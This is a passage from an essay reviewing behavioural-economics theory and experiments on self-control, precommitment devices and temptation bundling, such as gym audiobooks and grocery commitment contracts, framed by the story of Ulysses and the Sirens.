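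External controls may also weaken a person's later self-control. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, assume that people remember what they did better than why they did it, and so judge their willpower by their past behaviour. This would explain why a single lapse can undermine the personal rules that Ainslie described. After a period of outside control, people in the model are less likely to trust themselves to face a temptation at all. Bénabou and Tirole have controlling parents and rigid social norms in mind, but a man who has always tied himself to the mast would also know little about how he behaves untied, and the same may be true of a crew that has always had Orpheus.

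Personal rules can also do harm in this model, because people with little confidence in their willpower may treat every small choice as a test of it. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain miserliness, overwork and anorexia.

### Thinking further ahead

Newall and Peacey propose a remedy other than binding oneself or outplaying temptation. In their model, people discount the future at a constant rate, but only as far ahead as they have imagined, and ignore everything beyond that. An heir who thinks only a year ahead spends the whole inheritance in that year, though spreading it over ten would have brought more satisfaction.

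Newall and Peacey trace three kinds of mistake to a short horizon. People take up pleasures whose harms lie beyond it, as in addiction. They also put off unpleasant tasks whose benefits lie beyond it, and choose small early rewards over larger ones just beyond it.

Newall and Peacey explain why people plan well and then give in by adding a second assumption, that imagining a given stretch of time takes less effort the further away it is. Someone who makes a choice far in advance can therefore picture all of its consequences. When the moment arrives, the next few hours take up most of their attention, and they no longer picture the later consequences.

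The remedy is to think further ahead deliberately. If Ulysses's homecoming lies beyond his horizon, he gives it no value, so he lands, because landing is worth 6 and sailing on is worth 0. If he extends his horizon to include his homecoming, he values it almost in full and sails on. He also stays flexible, since he can still land when landing is worth 14.

Whether picturing the homecoming would work depends on which account of the problem is right. A person with ordinary present bias already sees the homecoming and gives it half weight, so picturing it again need not change the choice. A fine of just over 1 is enough to keep Ulysses aboard if he has present bias, but it must be more than 6 if he ignores the homecoming altogether.

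Newall and Peacey cite studies in which people who imagined their own future made more patient choices, but they have not tested the model itself. They suggest checking whether people sometimes ignore later consequences so completely that present bias cannot explain it. They have not yet found a test that would distinguish their model from several other rivals.

They accept that precommitment can still help people with short horizons, and Ulysses may be one of them, since Circe's warning did not stop him from wanting to land.

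## What experiments have found

### Binding in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment comparing binding with willpower, people waited for a better reward more often when they could remove the tempting alternative. Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, asked men to rate erotic pictures. The men then chose between immediately seeing a picture they mildly liked and waiting to see one they liked a lot. Every trial lasted the same time, so choosing the immediate picture did not bring the next trial sooner.

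In the willpower version, the lesser picture stayed available throughout the wait. In the precommitment version, the men could remove it at the start. In an opt-out version, they could say they would wait but still change their minds. Many did, especially when the delay was long, and this was dynamic inconsistency within a single trial, since they had known the length of the delay from the beginning.

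The 58 men in the main experiment chose the better picture more often when they could precommit than when they had to resist temptation. The test statistics imply an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. About 20 men in a brain scanner showed the same pattern. In the main experiment, precommitment also did better than having the men pick one picture at the outset with no way to go back. That choice was just as binding, so binding alone can't explain that difference.

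Crockett and colleagues report that the most impulsive men gained most from precommitment. However, they measured impulsivity by how often a man gave in during the willpower version and used the same score to calculate his gain, so some correlation would appear anyway.

In Toussaert's test for self-control costs, participants did a tedious attention task for pay and could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational true story by someone else in the room. Beforehand, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a free choice, and getting the story for certain. A random procedure then gave some people the choice even though they had asked for no access.

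Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on how strictly one counts, ranked having the story removed first, a free choice second, and getting the story for certain last. Nearly all of them predicted that they would resist, and only one of those who faced the choice gave in, compared with over 20% of the other participants. Only 2.5% of participants ranked the arrangements as people with present bias alone would, because such people expect to yield.

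Participants also did worse at the task when the story was available, perhaps because resisting it took self-control. But most people could resist this story, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to how many drinkers or gamblers would expect to give in.

### Binding at the supermarket and the gym

Many people will also bind themselves in everyday life if researchers offer them the chance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sirens in the Grocery Aisles* describes a trial that Janet Schwartz and colleagues published in 2014. Members of a South African health programme already got 25% off healthy groceries, yet these made up only about 30% of their food purchases. The researchers invited about 6,500 households to agree to lose the discount in any month when they failed to raise the healthy share by five percentage points. Those who joined could withdraw during the first month, but after that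 the commitment bound them for six months.

About 36% of the households joined, though they could gain nothing from it except a better diet. Those that joined raised the healthy share of their shopping by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while the control groups showed no comparable change. Some households missed the target and lost money. If the households that declined did not change their shopping, the average rise across everyone invited was about 1.3 points.

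Some people who accept such an offer are less sophisticated than Ulysses. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,248 people on contracts for going to the gym. Many people signed up, and the contracts significantly increased exercise. But some of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and from people's uncertainty about what a contract was worth to them.

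Mistakes of this kind can make a device harmful. In *When Commitment Fails*, John gives the example of a woman who tells her friends she will run a marathon, expecting the threat of embarrassment to overcome her laziness. If it does not, she gets no fitter and is embarrassed as well. The South African households that lost their discounts may have made the same mistake. Overconfidence is common. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions, in which 52% were confident they would succeed and 12% did.

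Binding can also hold people to a bad plan. Fávara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026) had people choose a snack in advance, then overrode some of their decisions and made them choose on the spot. People who had picked a healthy snack became less likely to choose one, as the story of Ulysses would suggest. But those who had picked an unhealthy snack became more likely to choose a healthy one, so holding them to their plan would have made their diet worse. Some of this pattern would appear even if people switched at random, since anyone who abandons a healthy snack can only switch to an unhealthy one, and vice versa.

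### The commitment puzzle

Many people accept restrictions, but Laibson (2018) observes in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that few companies sell them. Leaving aside devices that behavioural economists invented, his short list includes web-blocking software and an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand. People in experiments often accept a restriction but will rarely pay for one.

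Institutions often bind people against temptation. Colleges set deadlines and give pop quizzes, employers demand progress reports, and mortgages force borrowers to save. Hardly any institutions advertise these constraints, and colleges prefer to tell applicants about amenities such as climbing walls and lazy rivers.

Laibson calls this the commitment puzzle. If people foresaw their own lapses, we would expect institutions to advertise their deadlines. People who did not foresee their lapses would not want deadlines, and a firm could make more money by exploiting those lapses than by preventing them.

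Laibson's solution is that people are naive about themselves but can still judge an institution by its results. People taking a job can't work out how they will behave under every rule in the staff handbook, so they look at the firm's reputation and how satisfied its employees are. Firms whose rules help people work well do better on these measures, and so attract workers who never asked for the rules.

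This argument is theoretical, but there is experimental support for the naivety it assumes. Laibson cites an online experiment by Annastasia Fedyk (2017), whose participants gave delayed rewards about 82% of the weight they would have had without present bias. They guessed that the figure for other participants was 87%. They guessed 103% for themselves, which amounts to no bias.

The South African trial is consistent with Laibson's view, because joining was free and he expects even people who only partly foresee their lapses to accept a free commitment device.

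People may also give little credit for binding oneself against temptation. Rutgers' *New Insights on the Significance of Willpower to Self-Control* summarises four experiments that Bridges, Sripada and colleagues published in *Cognition* in 2022. Participants read about a man called Mo trying to avoid coffee, junk food, social media or socialising, and rated his self-control. They did not count it as self-control when Mo only arranged his life to avoid temptation. If he also used willpower, they gave him credit, but only because of the willpower. By that standard, Ulysses showed foresight but not self-control when he had himself tied to the mast.

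The ratings concern what people call self-control, and a method can work without being called that. Bridges also suspects that people need willpower to carry out plans for avoiding temptation. The brain scans by Crockett and colleagues loosely fit this idea. When men precommitted, activity in a region at the front of the brain became more closely linked to activity in regions that they and other men used to resist temptation.

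### Audiobooks at the gym

The closest tests of outplaying use temptation bundling, which pairs an immediate pleasure with a task whose benefit comes later. In *Holding the Hunger Games Hostage at the Gym*, Milkman, Minson and Volpp (2014) randomly divided 226 students and staff at an American university into three groups. One group chose four page-turning audiobooks, which the researchers put on an iPod that had to stay in a locker at the gym. Another group got audiobooks on their own iPods and was advised to listen only while exercising. The control group got a $25 bookshop voucher.

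| Average visits per person | Audiobooks in the locker | Audiobooks and advice | Voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–7, before Thanksgiving | 7.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Weeks 8–9, after Thanksgiving | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| All nine weeks | 9.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Milkman and colleagues estimate that the locker raised gym visits in the first week by 51%, from 0.94 to 1.42. Audiobooks with advice raised them by 29%, though this could be due to chance. Both effects shrank from week to week, and after the gym closed for Thanksgiving, the control group came more often than either of the other groups. Over all nine weeks, even the locker's effect was not statistically significant.

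Keeping the audiobooks in a gym locker combined a pleasure with a restriction, as if Orpheus had agreed to play only while the crew rowed for home. Milkman and colleagues class this as a commitment device. Unlike Ulysses's ropes, it left people free to skip the gym and watch television. It only stopped them from listening to those audiobooks anywhere else.

The advice group had the same kind of audiobooks without the locker and went to the gym less often than the locker group, which suggests that the restriction helped. But Milkman and colleagues tested each group only against the controls, not against each other. Before Thanksgiving the two groups differed by about 0.17 visits a week, barely more than the standard error of either estimate. There is also some evidence that the pleasure mattered, since the locker had a larger effect on people who had enjoyed their first workout.

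At the end of the study, the researchers offered participants a chance of winning an iPod with an audiobook, and asked what they would pay to have it locked in the gym for a month. About 61% would pay something, and the average offer was $6.91. This is an exception to Laibson's observation that people rarely pay for restrictions. But people who had already used the locker offered about $6 on average, while the control group offered nearly $10, or $8.59 excluding one person who offered $100. Using the locker may have made it less attractive, or the control group may have expected too much of it.

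In *Teaching temptation bundling to boost exercise*, Kirgios, Mandel and colleagues (2020) tested temptation bundling without keeping the audiobooks in a gym locker. They studied 6,792 members of an American gym chain who had joined a four-week exercise programme with reminders and small payments. Some got a code for a free audiobook, some got the code and a lesson in temptation bundling, and the rest got neither.

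Members who got both were 6.7 percentage points more likely than the controls to visit the gym in a given week of the programme. They were still 5.1 points more likely over the ten weeks afterwards. The results were similar when the researchers extended the follow-up to 17 weeks, so the benefit lasted longer than that of the locker.

The lesson itself added little. Kirgios and colleagues tested it on 2,334 gym members who used cardio machines or lifted weights, and so could listen while they exercised. During the programme, those who got the lesson made no more visits than those who got only the code. In the ten weeks after the programme, they were 3.2 percentage points more likely to visit in a given week.

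It is also doubtful how much of the benefit came from the audiobooks, because only 13% to 14% of these members downloaded one. In the larger comparison, people who got only the code made 0.23 more visits a week than the controls during the programme. If the downloaders accounted for that whole difference, they would each have made almost 1.8 extra visits a week, more than doubling the usual number.

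Kirgios and colleagues suggest that members may have inferred the strategy from the free audiobook and could then apply it to their own podcasts or television shows. When the researchers showed the programme's materials to 75 other gym-goers, 80% guessed that the audiobook was meant for the gym.

Some restriction remained without the locker, since about 79% of the members who got the lesson signed a pledge to keep their favourite entertainment for the gym. Bryan and colleagues would call this a soft commitment, because the only penalty for breaking it is psychological. The comparison with the controls is also weaker than in a simple randomised trial, because the chance of joining each group changed during recruitment and the researchers had to weight the results to correct for this.

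### Enjoying the better course

Research on immediate rewards comes closer to testing Orpheus's strategy without any binding. In *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals*, Woolley and Fishbach (2017) followed 96 people for two months and found that they kept up their New Year's resolutions better if they enjoyed them, while the delayed benefits did not predict persistence. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley et al. (2025) surveyed 2,000 Americans over a year, although only 577 completed the last survey. People who enjoyed their resolution more at one survey reported more success at the next, but people who considered it more important did not.

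Woolley et al. found the same pattern among 267 people in China after one month. They also studied 439 people who wanted to walk more, and those whose enjoyment was one standard deviation above average took about 1,250 more steps a day. These are correlations, and people may enjoy resolutions that are easy to keep. Allowing for ease and expected duration weakened the link between enjoyment and completing a resolution but did not remove it.

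Woolley et al. also ran a randomised experiment with an app that rates the health effects of food and cosmetics. They described it to some people as a fun game and to others as a useful source of information. Among the 763 people in the analysis, those told it was a game scanned an average of 11.6 products in 24 hours, against 9.2 for the others. The effect was small (0.21 standard deviations), and nobody knows whether it lasted beyond the day. Because the experiment restricted nobody, it separates outplaying from binding better than the locker experiment does.

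Two other experiments point the same way. Discover's *Focus On Right Now, Not The Distant Future, To Stay Motivated* reports that gym-goers told to pick a fun weightlifting routine did more repetitions than those told to pick the most useful one. Kirgios and colleagues describe a classroom experiment in which Woolley and Fishbach (2016) encouraged school students to enjoy music, snacks and coloured markers while doing difficult maths. These students persisted longer than those who were encouraged only to do the maths. In Chicago Booth's *Want your New Year’s Resolution to stick?*, Fishbach advises choosing a fun workout and adding music.

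People do not seem to expect enjoyment to matter so much. When Woolley et al. asked 400 people what would keep someone on a healthy diet, respondents tended to choose the diet's importance over its pleasures. Most people may therefore underestimate how much Orpheus's approach could help them, just as Fedyk's participants underestimated their need to bind themselves.

### Why these results cannot rank the strategies

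A search found no trial that randomly assigned some people to binding and others to an added pleasure. Comparing results from separate trials is a poor substitute because they measure different outcomes, such as percentage points of grocery spending, gym visits and scanned barcodes, which can't be converted to a common unit.

The effects are hard to compare, even in standard deviations. Precommitment produced a gain of about 0.7 in the picture experiment, which tested the same men under two conditions. The fun description produced a gain of 0.21 in the app experiment, which compared different people. The tasks and temptations also had little in common.

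The measured effect of a single method can vary widely with the period and the comparison group. Audiobooks with advice raised gym visits by 29% in the first week of the university trial, but did not raise them over the full nine weeks. At the gym chain, they raised visits during the programme by 10% compared with no audiobook, but not compared with an audiobook without advice.

The participants also differ. The South African result is for households that chose to risk their discount, which may have been the ones most ready to change. Milkman and colleagues assigned people to the locker whether or not they would have chosen it.

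Most of these trials also record only what people did, so they miss any effort that a restriction saves people and any pleasure that an audiobook gives someone who would have gone to the gym anyway. To rank the methods, researchers would have to assign people with the same task to a restriction, a pleasure, both or neither, and record how they felt as well as what they did.
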